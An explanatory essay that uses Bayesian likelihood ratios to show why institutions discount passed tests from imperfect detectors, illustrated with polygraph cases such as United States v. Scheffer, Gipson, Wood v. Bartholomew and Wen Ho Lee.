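# Why institutions disregard exculpatory evidence from imperfect detectors

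## How much a pass and a fail should each count

A detector is a test, examiner or computer program that sorts people, texts or AI models into "flagged" and "not flagged", sometimes wrongly. Examples include a polygraph examiner who infers lies from a suspect's pulse and breathing, a firearms examiner who compares the marks on two bullets, a score that predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date, and a program that judges whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. A fail is inculpatory, or evidence of guilt, deception or danger, while a pass is exculpatory, or evidence of innocence, honesty or safety. Courts, security agencies, laboratories and universities often act on a detector's fails and disregard its passes.

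Three defendants in a Houston drug case passed polygraph tests that supported their account of an unlawful luggage search. The trial judge, who thought the polygraph "extremely effective as a law enforcement tool", refused to consider the results, according to the appeal ruling in *United States of America versus Miriam Henao Posado* (DeMoss, 1995).

An institution can be right to discount a detector's passes to some extent. The discounting becomes unsound, asymmetric use when the institution gives weight to the detector's fails but gives its passes less weight than the error rates support. The reverse is also asymmetric use. To tell whether a discount is justified, we need to know how much a pass should count, which we can calculate with basic probability theory.

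### Error rates, thresholds and likelihood ratios

A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent or honest cases that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of guilty or deceptive cases that it misses. Statisticians often report the same information as sensitivity, the share of guilty cases that the detector flags, and specificity, the share of innocent cases that it passes. A detector's two error rates can be far apart, so a single "accuracy" figure is a poor guide to how much a pass or a fail should count.

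Most detectors produce a score and flag a case when its score reaches a threshold. Moving the threshold trades false positives against false negatives, because a threshold that catches more of the guilty also flags more of the innocent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a scientific committee of the US National Academies, describes polygraph thresholds as policy choices, and the committee found little awareness of this among the agencies that run the tests. Engineers make the same choice when they set the threshold for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity to judge whether the model is lying.

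Examiners reading the same data differ in how readily they judge someone guilty. The National Research Council describes a 1981 experiment in which six interpreters read the polygraph charts of 15 guilty and 15 innocent people and rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-category scale. If the same cutoff on that scale had been applied to all six, the most conservative interpreter would have flagged 27 percent of the innocent people and the most liberal 76 percent. A detector's error rate therefore depends on the person reading it as well as on the detector itself.

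The base rate is the share of guilty or deceptive cases in the group tested, before anyone knows a result. It gives the starting point, and it is easiest to handle as odds. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of guilt of 1 to 999. A test result then changes the odds by a simple multiplication, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the person is guilty than if the person is innocent. A ratio above 1 favours guilt, a ratio below 1 favours innocence, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds where they were. A detector with two results has two likelihood ratios, which *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era*, a 2024 article on coronavirus testing, writes out in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

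likelihood ratio of a fail = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The likelihood ratio for a fail is the share of guilty people who fail divided by the share of innocent people who fail. The ratio for a pass is the share of guilty people who pass divided by the share of innocent people who pass. Neither formula contains the base rate, so a forensic scientist can report the strength of a finding without taking a view on the rest of the case. UK government guidance likewise has forensic scientists weigh a finding under two competing propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defence's, and usually express the conclusion as a likelihood ratio.

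### Why a fail and a pass must move belief in opposite directions

Suppose an investigator thinks that a fail would make an employee more suspect and that a pass would change nothing. The investigator knows beforehand that one of the two will happen. On average, then, suspicion of the employee would rise merely because somebody ordered a test, whatever the employee had done. Those beliefs do not fit together, and the law of total probability shows why:

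P(guilty) = P(fail) × P(guilty | fail) + P(pass) × P(guilty | pass)

Here P(guilty | fail) is the probability of guilt given a fail. In the equation, the probability of guilt before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a fail and after a pass. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if a fail raises the probability of guilt, a pass must lower it. Anyone who accepts that a detector's fails are evidence of guilt must therefore accept that its passes are evidence of innocence.

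The two movements need not be equal in size. Rearranging the equation gives the exact relation:

P(fail) × (rise in probability after a fail) = P(pass) × (drop in probability after a pass)

The rarer result moves belief further. If a detector flags one person in a hundred, it can be correct to give a fail a great deal of weight and a pass very little.

Polygraph examiners may also call a chart "inconclusive". The National Research Council found that the rate of inconclusive results ranged from 0 to 50 percent across nine sets of US Defense Department data. The average must then include all three results, so if a fail raises suspicion, passes and inconclusive charts taken together must lower it.

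### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A National Research Council committee worked through an imaginary screening programme that shows how much the weights of a pass and a fail can differ. A government tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The committee assumed a more accurate polygraph than it thought likely in the field, and calculated the results at several thresholds. The likelihood ratios in the last two columns are calculated from its counts.

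| Setting | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass | Others who pass | A fail multiplies the odds by | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 5 | 9,650 | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 51 | 1.25 |

At the sensitive setting, 80 percent of the spies and 16 percent of the loyal employees (1,598 of 9,990) fail. A fail therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5 (80 divided by 16), which means it multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by 5. Since 20 percent of the spies and 84 percent of the loyal employees pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.24 and divides those odds by about 4.2. The two results carry nearly the same weight, so an agency that acted on fails at this setting but treated passes as worthless would discard almost half of the evidence the test can provide.

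At the strict setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, about 0.4 percent, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. A fail therefore multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by about 50, while a pass divides them by only 1.25, so an agency would be right to give a pass hardly any weight. This setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, which illustrates how little we can learn from overall accuracy.

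Spies are so rare that any one employee is unlikely to be one after either result. After a fail at the sensitive setting, the probability of being a spy is 8 in 1,606, or about 1 in 200. After a pass, it is 2 in 8,394, or about 1 in 4,200. The probability before the test was 1 in 1,000, so a fail raises it by 0.40 percentage points and a pass lowers it by 0.08. Fails make up 16 percent of the results and passes 84 percent, so the two changes cancel out when weighted by how often each result occurs, as the law of total probability requires.

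The National Research Council also applied the same test to a hypothetical group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the sensitive setting, 4,800 fail, of whom 4,000 are guilty, and 5,200 pass, of whom 1,000 are guilty. The likelihood ratios have not changed, but the probability of guilt is now 83 percent after a fail and 19 percent after a pass. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article by committee members in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that almost 17 percent of the suspects who fail are innocent. In the members' judgment, failing such a test would leave reasonable doubt about guilt.

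A low base rate can therefore make a pass look less informative than it is. The National Research Council warned security officials that a pass adds little to what they already knew from the rarity of spies, especially in a programme that fails hardly anyone. That is correct for a strict threshold, but with a sensitive one, a pass cuts the odds that the employee is a spy to a quarter of what they were. The reduction seems small only because the odds were already tiny. If an official dismisses a pass because the employee was almost certainly loyal anyway, the same reasoning applies to a fail, since an employee who fails is still 99.5 percent likely to be loyal.

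All these figures are based on a simple assumed shape for the trade-off between the two errors. The National Research Council cautioned readers against taking the figures literally, but expected their orders of magnitude to hold for any credible alternative shape.

### Unequal error rates

Four things can justify giving a pass less weight than a fail, and the strict setting was an example of the simplest. A detector that rarely flags anyone misses many of the guilty, and the more of them it misses, the weaker its passes are as evidence of innocence. Anyone who knows the error rates can calculate how much less a pass should count for this reason.

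Whether a pass or a fail counts for more can depend on the threshold. For a less accurate test than the one in the spy example, the National Research Council compared a "friendly" threshold, which flags 50 percent of liars and 12 percent of truthful people, with a "suspicious" one, which flags 88 percent of liars and 50 percent of truthful people. At the friendly threshold, a fail multiplies the odds of lying by about 4.2, while a pass divides them by only 1.8. At the suspicious threshold, a fail multiplies the odds by 1.8 and a pass divides them by 4.2. An agency that uses the suspicious threshold therefore can't cite error rates as a reason to ignore passes, because its passes are more informative than its fails.

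Some passes may also be much weaker evidence than others. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood sugar test that counts a reading of 98 or more as positive for diabetes. A positive result multiplies the odds of diabetes by 12, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.42. Yet readings between 93 and 98, which count as negative, are 1.17 times as likely in diabetic people as in healthy people, so a patient in that range passes with a score that points very slightly towards disease. The figure of 0.42 is an average over clear and narrow passes, so a decision-maker who can see the score should use it instead. The same applies to a fail that only just reaches the threshold.

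Examiners can shift the threshold without changing the scoring rules. They told the National Research Council that they could influence an examinee's physiological reactions, and they typically gave little weight to a chart from a test held under conditions friendly to the examinee. If friendly conditions do let more liars pass, examiners are right to do this. By the same reasoning, a hostile test should make more truthful people fail, so a fail from a hostile test should be given similarly little weight.

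### Selective reporting

A likelihood ratio calculated from error rates applies only if the decision-maker would see the result of a given test whether it was a pass or a fail. A defendant who tests in private can violate this condition by repeating the test and disclosing only a pass.

Suppose the sensitive setting from the spy example allows five independent private tries. A guilty person fails each test with probability 0.8 and all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance of at least one pass is about 0.67. For an innocent person, who fails each test with probability 0.16, that chance is above 0.999. The likelihood ratio of a disclosed pass is therefore about 0.67 divided by 1, which means the pass reduces the odds of guilt by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 4.2 for a single test. With ten tries, the factor drops to 1.1. At the strict setting, where a guilty person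 passes four times in five, five tries reduce the factor from 1.25 to almost 1.

A pass loses weight because the test is repeated. If every suspect takes exactly one test and discloses it only after a pass, 20 percent of the guilty and 84 percent of the innocent still have a pass to disclose, so the factor stays at 4.2. A guilty person who fails once because of a strong bodily reaction to the question will probably react the same way next time, so five real tries usually weaken a pass less than five independent ones would. The factor of 1.5 therefore reflects the largest discount for five tries. A court that doesn't know how many tries there were has to place the factor somewhere between 4.2 and barely above 1.

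Investigators can do the reverse and repeat a test until the employee fails. If an agency tests an innocent employee five times at the sensitive setting and counts any fail, the employee has a 58 percent chance of failing at least once. A reported fail then multiplies the odds of guilt by about 1.7 instead of 5. An institution that discounts private passes because the employee may have repeated the test should also disclose how many times it ran its own tests.

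American courts usually express this worry in terms of what the examinee has at stake. In *Order Excluding Polygraph Evidence*, Donald, a federal trial judge in Tennessee, cites the precedent that polygraph evidence obtained by one side alone is "almost never admissible", because a person who tests without a prior agreement has nothing to lose from the result. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* gives prosecutors the same line of cases. Part of the worry is that failed tests stay hidden. Another part is that an examinee who does not fear exposure may react less, and that an examiner paid by the defence may be lenient.

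There is little evidence that examiners hired by the defence are lenient. Matte and Reuss (1990), in *Field Study of the "Friendly Polygraphist" Concept*, looked at 39 tests that examiners had conducted for defence lawyers under attorney-client privilege. The examiners scored 34 of the 39 clients as deceptive, and later information confirmed those results. The sample is small, but these examiners were not passing clients freely, since they failed 87 percent of them. A court may never hear about failures like these, because privilege allows a lawyer to keep a failed test secret.

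The Houston defendants had dealt with most of this objection in advance. DeMoss recounts that well before the tests, their lawyers invited the prosecution to take part and offered to let it use the results however it wanted, but the prosecution declined. The defendants could still have taken an earlier test in secret, but promising an opponent the use of an unknown result carries a real risk. The appeals court gave weight to that risk and sent the case back to the trial judge, without deciding whether the tests were reliable enough to admit. However, prior agreement does not fix a bad test. Issues in Science and Technology points out that no research supports the belief that agreed tests are more accurate, and in the Tennessee case the judge excluded a fail even though the defendant had agreed beforehand to let the jury hear it.

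Disclosing every test result works better than guessing at motives. In *State v. Pleasant* (1978), the Washington Court of Appeals knew the results of all three tests the defendant had taken. The first two were inconclusive. The police examiner scored the third as truthful, but a second expert thought it leaned "only slightly" that way. The court didn't have to guess whether there were undisclosed fails, and it could count the pass as one doubtful result out of three.

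Economists have asked what a decision-maker should do when full disclosure is impossible. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, model someone who runs tests in private, one after another, and hides unfavourable results. If the tests are precise enough, this person can still persuade a rational decision-maker by producing enough favourable results. In the example above, a guilty person with five independent tries at the sensitive setting has a 6 percent chance of collecting three passes and an innocent person has a 97 percent chance, so three disclosed passes still divide the odds of guilt by about 17. Persuasion fails in the model when only a limited number of results can reach the decision-maker and the person testing has very much at stake. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* finds that if a biased adviser and a decision-maker differ sharply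 enough over which errors matter, the decision-maker does at least as well when the adviser tests in private as when every test is public. Secrecy therefore lowers the value of a pass by an amount that depends on the number of tries and the quality of the test, but does not by itself reduce it to zero.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is anything a guilty or deceptive subject does to get a pass. Conscious effort can alter every bodily signal a polygraph records, and the National Research Council found enough research to justify concern that people can learn to do this, though it remained unclear whether examiners can spot the attempt. The incentive to try is greatest where the stakes are highest, so countermeasures are a much stronger reason to discount a pass from a trained foreign agent than one from a frightened clerk.

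If half of the spies tested at the sensitive setting have learned a way to pass every time, and the other half still pass 20 percent of the time, then 60 percent of all spies pass. Loyal employees still pass 84 percent of the time, so a pass divides the odds that someone is a spy by 1.4 instead of 4.2.

But the same spies have also stopped failing, so the share of spies who fail has dropped from 80 to 40 percent. Loyal employees fail as often as before, so a fail now multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 2.5 instead of 5. If four-fifths of the spies had the method, both results would be useless. Officials who discount a pass because real spies know how to beat the machine are justified only if they also discount a fail, since the people who still fail are increasingly loyal employees and untrained spies.

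### Unequal costs of error

Error rates, hidden tests and countermeasures all affect how strong a result is as evidence. The consequences of a mistake matter only afterwards, when an institution has weighed the evidence and decides what to do. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* recommends dividing the work in the same way, with scientists measuring how often and under what circumstances a lie detector errs, and the law setting the cutoff on policy grounds.

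According to decision theory, an institution should act against a person when the odds of guilt exceed the harm of acting against an innocent person divided by the harm of sparing a guilty one. Suppose that a missed spy does as much harm as 500 needless investigations. The agency should then investigate anyone whose odds of being a spy are above 1 to 500. An untested employee, at 1 to 999, is below that cutoff. A fail at the sensitive setting raises the odds to 1 to 200, which is above the cutoff, and a pass lowers them to about 1 to 4,200. If a missed spy is instead as bad as 10,000 needless investigations, every employee is above the cutoff whatever the test shows, and it is reasonable to keep investigating someone who has passed. It is also reasonable to skip the test, unless the agency wants it for another purpose such as deterrence.

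High stakes can thus excuse an agency for not acting on a pass, but it should still keep the pass in mind, because it needs the right starting odds when new evidence arrives. An anonymous tip that multiplies the odds by 20 would bring an untested employee to about 1 to 50 and an employee who had passed to about 1 to 210. If the agency opens investigations at 1 to 100, it would investigate the untested employee but not the one who had passed.

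The standard of proof in a criminal trial favours the defendant, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The law leaves that standard vague, but the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) sets it at 95 percent for the sake of argument, or odds of 19 to 1. The defendant then only has to bring the odds of guilt back below 19 to 1, not prove innocence. A pass that is only modest evidence of innocence can do that, even when a fail from the same detector would be far too weak to convict.

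Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar at the University of Virginia, based an argument on this difference in "Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?" (2010). The University of Virginia School of Law's *Schauer* reports his example, lie detection by brain scan, whose accuracy he conservatively put at 60 percent. Schauer held that such a scan is far too weak to convict someone on its own, but strong enough to raise a reasonable doubt when the defence offers it.

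The first half of the argument is plainly right, and the second depends on the rest of the case. If the scan is right 60 percent of the time for both liars and truth-tellers, a pass divides the odds of guilt by 1.5. That would lower a 96 percent probability of guilt to 94 percent, below the threshold for conviction, but it would lower a 99 percent probability only to 98.5 percent, which is still above it. A pass on the sensitive polygraph divides the odds by 4.2, so it would create reasonable doubt in any case weaker than about 98.8 percent. A fail could raise a case above the threshold only if the other evidence had already brought the probability of guilt to about 79 percent.

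The unequal harms of false passes and false fails therefore cannot justify discounting passes in every setting. In security screening, where a single missed spy may do enormous harm, they are a reason for caution after a pass. In a criminal court, they are a reason to let a pass affect the verdict more than a fail of the same strength. A judge's fears that jurors will trust a machine too much, or that rival experts will waste the court's time, apply as much to a fail as to a pass. When an institution sets a pass aside, the question is whether the facts show unequal error rates, selective reporting, countermeasures and unequal harms large enough, taken together, to explain the discount.

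## Passed polygraphs in court: United States v. Scheffer

In 1998 the US Supreme Court considered for the first time whether a defendant has a constitutional right to introduce a passed polygraph as evidence. The defendant, Edward Scheffer, was an Air Force informant who had passed a test given by the government's own examiner. The Court upheld the rule that had kept the result out of his trial, although most of the usual reasons for distrusting a defendant's passed polygraph did not apply to him.

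### How examiners run and score the test

In criminal cases, examiners commonly use a comparison-question test, which mixes relevant questions, about the crime, with comparison questions, about misconduct in general. Raskin, Harland and Podlesny (1978), in *Validity and Reliability of Detection of Deception*, describe an experiment with 48 prisoners in British Columbia, half of whom had stolen $20 from a drawer on the researchers' instructions. One relevant question was "Did you take that $20?" One comparison question was "Have you ever taken anything of value from an employer?" Many people have, so even an innocent person may feel uneasy answering no.

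In theory, people react most to the questions that threaten them most. A thief should react more to the relevant questions, while an innocent person, who knows that the denial about the $20 is true, should worry more about the comparison questions. The examiner asks the questions at least three times while sensors record breathing, sweating and blood flow, then scores the differences between the reactions. A total of +6 or more is a pass, −6 or less is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive.

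The method depends on good comparison questions, which the examiner works out in an interview before the test. Orne (1972), in *Implications of laboratory research for the detection of deception*, reminded an audience of polygraph examiners that no bodily reaction is specific to lying. A truthful suspect can therefore fail if the accusation frightens them more than the comparison questions do.

### Scheffer's test and trial

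According to the Court's principal opinion in *United States v. Scheffer* (Thomas, 1998), Scheffer volunteered in March 1992 to work as an informant for the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. His supervisors told him to expect occasional drug tests and polygraphs. He gave a urine sample on April 7 and took a polygraph three days later, before the laboratory had reported the result. The agency's examiner asked whether he had used illegal drugs since joining the Air Force, whether he had lied to the agency about drugs, and whether he had told anyone except his parents about his work. Scheffer answered no each time, and the examiner saw no sign of deception.

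Scheffer disappeared from his base at the end of April, and a patrolman in Iowa arrested him 13 days later. His urine sample contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, a military criminal trial, he testified that he had not knowingly taken any drug while working for the agency. The polygraph was evidence about whether he had taken the drug knowingly, which the urine test could not show because the sample would test positive either way.

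Gershman (1998) points out in *Lie Detection* that the prosecution argued throughout the trial that Scheffer was a liar. But the judge refused to let him introduce the polygraph test he had passed. The court convicted him on every charge, including his absence and 17 bad cheques, and sentenced him to 30 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

### Gipson and Military Rule 707

The judge applied Military Rule of Evidence 707, which bars all polygraph results from courts-martial, along with any mention that someone took, refused or offered to take a test. (A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence has the same number but is unrelated.) The President issued the military rule in 1991 in response to *United States v. Gipson*, a 1987 decision of the highest military appeals court.

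Gipson was accused of selling LSD aboard a Navy ship. According to Judge Cox's appeal opinion, Gipson paid for a private polygraph and passed it, but a Navy examiner scored him as deceptive. The trial judge excluded both results. Gipson's lawyer objected that the private examiner had asked about the specific sales in the charges, while the Navy examiner had asked whether Gipson had ever possessed or sold drugs aboard the ship. A sailor who had possessed drugs on board but had not made those sales could pass the first test and fail the second without either examiner making a mistake.

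The appeals court held that Gipson was entitled to try to show that his test was reliable. Cox placed the polygraph in a middle category of scientific evidence, between fingerprints, which judges accept without proof of reliability, and astrology, which they can reject without a hearing. He also wrote that admissibility was not "a one-way street". If the defence could use polygraph results, so could the prosecution, for instance when one of its witnesses had passed.

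Under this decision, trial judges still had a good deal of control. Pratt (1990) describes a judge in *United States v. Pope* who heard the evidence for a test's reliability and then excluded the result anyway. In *United States v. Rodriguez*, a judge let a government examiner testify that the accused had failed a polygraph when he denied using cocaine. The highest military appeals court ruled that this was an error because the prosecution had not shown that the test was reliable, so failed tests had to meet the same standard as passed ones.

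Rule 707 replaced this case-by-case approach with a ban. In *United States v. Lynn*, the accused had passed a private test and offered to take a government one, but the government declined. The rule took effect while he awaited trial, and he lost the chance to argue for admitting his result.

### Three grounds for the ban, and one majority

Scheffer won in the military appeals court by three votes to two, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. Thomas gave three reasons for upholding Rule 707, but a majority supported only one of them.

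Eight of the nine justices agreed that the polygraph's reliability was uncertain enough to justify a complete ban. Thomas cited laboratory studies that put its accuracy at about 87 percent, and critics who put it little above a coin toss in the field. He reasoned that nobody could know whether an examiner was right in a particular case, and that rulemakers could reasonably respond by excluding every result. The eight also agreed that the ban had not significantly impaired Scheffer's defence. He could still testify that he had not knowingly taken drugs, and had lost only an expert's opinion that he was telling the truth.

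Thomas's other two reasons had four votes each. One was that deciding who is lying is the jury's job, and that jurors may defer to an expert whose machine seems infallible. The other was that every polygraph would lead to a side dispute about the questions, the examiner's skill and possible countermeasures.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the eight justices who upheld the ban, rejected the argument about jurors. He noted that the drafters of the military rules had thought court-martial members less likely to give undue weight to psychiatric experts. Stevens, the only dissenter, cited research in which jurors weighed polygraph results along with the other evidence. In one study, the results had no effect on jurors who also heard expert testimony about the test's limits.

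Kennedy also saw "much inconsistency" between the government's heavy use of polygraphs in vital security decisions and its argument in court that they were inaccurate. According to Stevens, the Defense Department ran more than 400,000 tests between 1981 and 1997. Thomas replied in a footnote that the government used polygraphs mainly to screen personnel, and to a lesser extent in investigations, and that these uses had less severe consequences than use at a trial.

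Thomas was right that frequent use of the polygraph does not prove that it is accurate. Cox had wondered in Gipson's case whether the machine was "hocus-pocus" that induced guilty people to confess. But a difference in consequences does not change how strong a result is as evidence, and in a criminal trial that difference is a reason to admit a passed test.

The government had also changed its position on blanket bans. In the Houston drug case, it had agreed that they were no longer viable after *Daubert*, a 1993 ruling that told federal judges to assess the reliability of scientific evidence themselves. Scheffer raised this concession, and the U.S. Department of Justice responded to it in its reply brief. The Court decided only that rulemakers were free to choose a ban, and four of the eight justices who upheld it doubted that it was wise.

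### Are passes more reliable than fails?

Stevens argued that Scheffer's pass deserved more trust than a fail would have. Many studies put the polygraph's accuracy at 85 to 90 percent, he wrote, and even studies that its critics cited put it at 70 percent. Research also showed that examiners were more likely to call an innocent person guilty than to call a guilty person innocent. Cox had suggested in Gipson's case that passes might be more reliable for the same reason.

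Suppose the test flags 20 percent of innocent people and misses 10 percent of guilty ones. Then 80 percent of the innocent and 10 percent of the guilty pass, so a pass divides the odds of guilt by 8. Since 90 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent fail, a fail multiplies the odds by 4.5. With these error rates, a pass is much stronger evidence than a fail, as Stevens claimed.

The same holds more generally. If *a* is the false positive rate and *b* the false negative rate, a pass moves the odds further than a fail when

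(1 − a) / b > (1 − b) / a

which rearranges to

(a − b)(1 − a − b) > 0

The second bracket is positive for any detector that does better than chance, so a pass from such a detector is stronger evidence than a fail whenever its false positive rate is higher than its false negative rate.

This does not make every pass more likely to be correct than a fail. If other evidence makes a defendant's guilt 90 percent probable, a pass lowers the probability to 53 percent and a fail raises it to 98 percent. More than half of the passes from such defendants would be wrong, compared with about 2 percent of the fails. Even so, no criminal court should convict someone whose guilt is only 53 percent probable. If the other evidence against Scheffer made knowing drug use 95 percent probable, his pass would lower that to about 70 percent.

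The assumed false negative rate of 10 percent may be too low. Orne observed that police usually stop investigating a suspect who passes, so they rarely find out if that suspect was guilty. Field studies are therefore likely to undercount false negatives. If the true rate were 25 percent, a pass would divide the odds by 3.2 and a fail would multiply them by 3.75, which would reverse Stevens's ranking. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem because they know who is guilty, but their volunteers have far less to lose than real suspects.

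A pass on a less accurate test would still be some evidence of innocence. If the polygraph were right 70 percent of the time for both the guilty and the innocent, a pass would divide the odds of guilt by 2.3 and lower a 95 percent probability of guilt to 89 percent. At the coin-toss accuracy that Thomas mentioned, neither a pass nor a fail would be evidence of anything, and investigators would have no reason to suspect someone for failing.

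### The friendly examiner objection

Courts have also worried that a guilty defendant can pass a private test because nothing depends on it. Orne's research gives this objection some support. He and a colleague asked volunteers to choose a numbered card and then deny having chosen it. Their skin reactions revealed the card only slightly more often than chance would. The detection rate was far above chance in another group, who were first told in a recording that only intelligent and mature people could fool a lie detector. A suspect whose lawyer will hide a failed test may likewise care too little to react. Matte and Reuss also trace to Orne the worry that examiners may favour defence clients to get more work from their lawyers.

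The psychologists David Raskin and Charles Honts have both defended the polygraph, and their work offers some replies. Under the scoring system that Raskin and colleagues used, a suspect cannot pass just by staying calm, because a pass requires stronger reactions to the comparison questions than to the relevant ones. Someone who fears neither should score close to zero, which is inconclusive. The prisoners in British Columbia had only a $20 bonus at stake, yet the researchers still concluded that such tests were highly accurate. Honts (1998) recalls a defence lawyer's client who failed his test and later confessed. This is only one case, but most of the defence clients in Matte and Reuss's study also failed.

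These replies do not solve the problem of selective reporting, although hiding a failed test carries some risk. In an article from American University, a defence lawyer named Aleo calls private polygraphs dangerous despite attorney-client privilege, because the client might mention a failed test to a friend or disclose it in a deposition.

The objection does not fit Scheffer's test. The government arranged it, and the examiner worked for the investigators, who would have learned of a fail immediately. Scheffer had good reason to fear exposure if he was lying, because he had already given them a urine sample. The laboratory's findings were not yet available, so they could not have influenced the examiner.

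Scheffer could have used countermeasures, but Stevens cited research which found that people need specific training, not just information, to beat the test. The main reason to discount Scheffer's pass is therefore the polygraph's error rates, and on most of the estimates in the case, the pass would still have some value as evidence.

### Polygraphs in offender supervision

Rule 707 applies to both sides, so a military prosecutor cannot introduce a failed polygraph either. Civilian appeals courts have enforced similar bans against prosecutors. Gershman lists cases in which these courts found reversible misconduct because a prosecutor had revealed that a defendant failed a polygraph or that a key witness passed one.

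A ban on polygraph results can hurt the defence more even if it applies equally to both sides. Courts generally admit what a defendant said during a polygraph session, so if a suspect confesses after failing, the prosecution can use the confession. A suspect who passes gains nothing comparable to show a jury. Police usually stop treating someone who passes as a serious suspect, but if the person is charged anyway, as Scheffer was by the military, the defence may have no way to use the result.

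Comparing trials with the supervision of convicted offenders makes the asymmetry clearer. In *Trial by Machine*, Roth (2016) argues that the American state attacks the polygraph as unreliable at trial, where defendants usually offer the results, but "routinely" relies on it in hearings to revoke probation. She argues that the state benefits in those hearings from the polygraph's popular reputation as a truth machine. In a Jotwell review of her article, Tal Zarsky describes a wider pattern in which the state uses machines to stop guilty people from going free, but objects when the defence wants to use them to protect the innocent.

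Public anger about repeat offending led more US states to make polygraphs a condition of release for sex offenders, according to research that Maloney (2012) cites. The tests help officials learn about an offender's past and check compliance with the terms of release, according to other research in the same survey.

The results have less legal force than Roth's summary suggests. Minnesota and many other states do not let courts revoke someone's probation based on a polygraph, according to All Rise's *Polygraphs and Treatment Courts* (2023). In *State v. Nowacki* (2016), the Minnesota Court of Appeals accepted that trial judges could order tests but ruled that they could not treat the results as evidence of a violation. A failed test might still lead an officer to question the person or search a home.

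All Rise also describes an offender who passed repeated tests about child pornography before an unannounced search of his computers and phone found 59 suspected images. Someone who can beat the test once can probably do it again, so several passes from the same person are weaker evidence than the same number of independent passes. Each extra test also exposes people who obey the rules to another risk of a false fail.

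In England and Wales, the Offender Management Act 2007 allows polygraph tests as a condition of release for certain sexual offenders, and Parliament extended the power to terrorist offenders in 2021. Section 30 of the Act prevents prosecutors from using the offender's bodily reactions, or anything the offender said during the session, as evidence in a criminal trial of that offender. Officials can still use this information when deciding how to supervise the offender or whether to return them to prison.

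Revoking probation requires less proof than convicting someone, which may justify acting on weaker evidence there. That difference cannot explain why a passed polygraph should count for nothing at a trial, where the defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. The scientists writing in Issues in Science and Technology take a more consistent position. They think courts are right to be sceptical of polygraphs, and that police and security agencies should also rely on them as little as possible.

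### Wood v. Bartholomew and the witness who failed

A prosecution witness's failed polygraph can help a defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wood v. Bartholomew* (1995) concerns Dwayne Bartholomew, who admitted robbing a laundromat in Tacoma, Washington, but said he had shot the attendant by accident. His brother Rodney testified that Bartholomew had planned to "leave no witnesses". Before the trial, prosecutors had asked Rodney to take a polygraph, and the examiner concluded that he was deceptive in denying that he helped with the robbery. The prosecutors did not tell the defence about this.

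American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the trial's outcome. The Supreme Court held that Rodney's failed polygraph did not meet this standard. Washington law did not allow lawyers to use polygraph results even to challenge a witness, and the Court considered it speculative that the result would have led the defence to other useful evidence. The vote was 5 to 4, according to Ballotpedia's *Tana Wood, Superintendent, Washington State Penitentiary v. Dwayne Earl Bartholomew*.

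The decision is defensible on its facts. Rodney's failed result concerned his own part in the robbery, and the case against his brother was strong. The revolver had to be cocked by hand before each shot, and it had fired twice. But the decision allows prosecutors to test their own witness, learn that he failed and withhold the result. The prosecutors here had considered the test useful enough to request, and the result could have given the defence a reason to investigate Rodney's story more closely, even without mentioning it to the jury.

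### Where defendants can use a pass

In 1998, New Mexico was the only state that generally admitted polygraph evidence without prior agreement between the parties, according to Thomas. Its Rule 11-707 sets minimum standards for examiners and tests. It also requires anyone who offers a result to list any earlier polygraphs the same person took in the matter, which makes it harder to hide a failed test.

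In other courts, a defendant often needs the prosecution's consent to introduce a passed polygraph. Gershman reported in 1998 that most federal circuits and many state courts admitted polygraphs by stipulation, an agreement that typically covers the examiner, the questions and what the parties will use the result for. If the parties agree before the test, the defendant can't hide a failed result, but requiring agreement also lets prosecutors keep out a passed one. In a court-martial, Rule 707 excludes the result even if both sides agree to admit it.

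Gershman thought the Supreme Court would probably take up the question again and might reach a different result. As of 2026 the Court has not overruled Scheffer, and Rule 707 still bars polygraph evidence from courts-martial. Most states exclude polygraph results or admit them only if both sides agree. Many federal trial judges have discretion to admit them but seldom do.

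## Passed polygraphs in security agencies: Wen Ho Lee and the Pentagon's leak tests

Security agencies have no rule like the one that kept Scheffer's polygraph out of his court-martial, so their officials see both passes and fails and decide for themselves what to do about them. In one of the best-documented cases, Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, took three government polygraphs between 1984 and 1999. He passed the first two, but officials later reread the second as a fail. According to the National Research Council's *The Wen Ho Lee Case and the Polygraph* (2003), an appendix to its polygraph review, the case led Congress to require polygraph screening at the Energy Department, which owns the laboratory.

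### The 1984 pass

In December 1982 an FBI wiretap recorded Lee calling a former employee of another weapons laboratory, whom the bureau suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee first denied making the call. He later told agents that he had sent unclassified papers to nuclear researchers in Taiwan without clearing them first, and had thought the man was in trouble for doing the same. This account comes from *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Specter, 2000), which Arlen Specter wrote as a US senator investigating the government's handling of the case.

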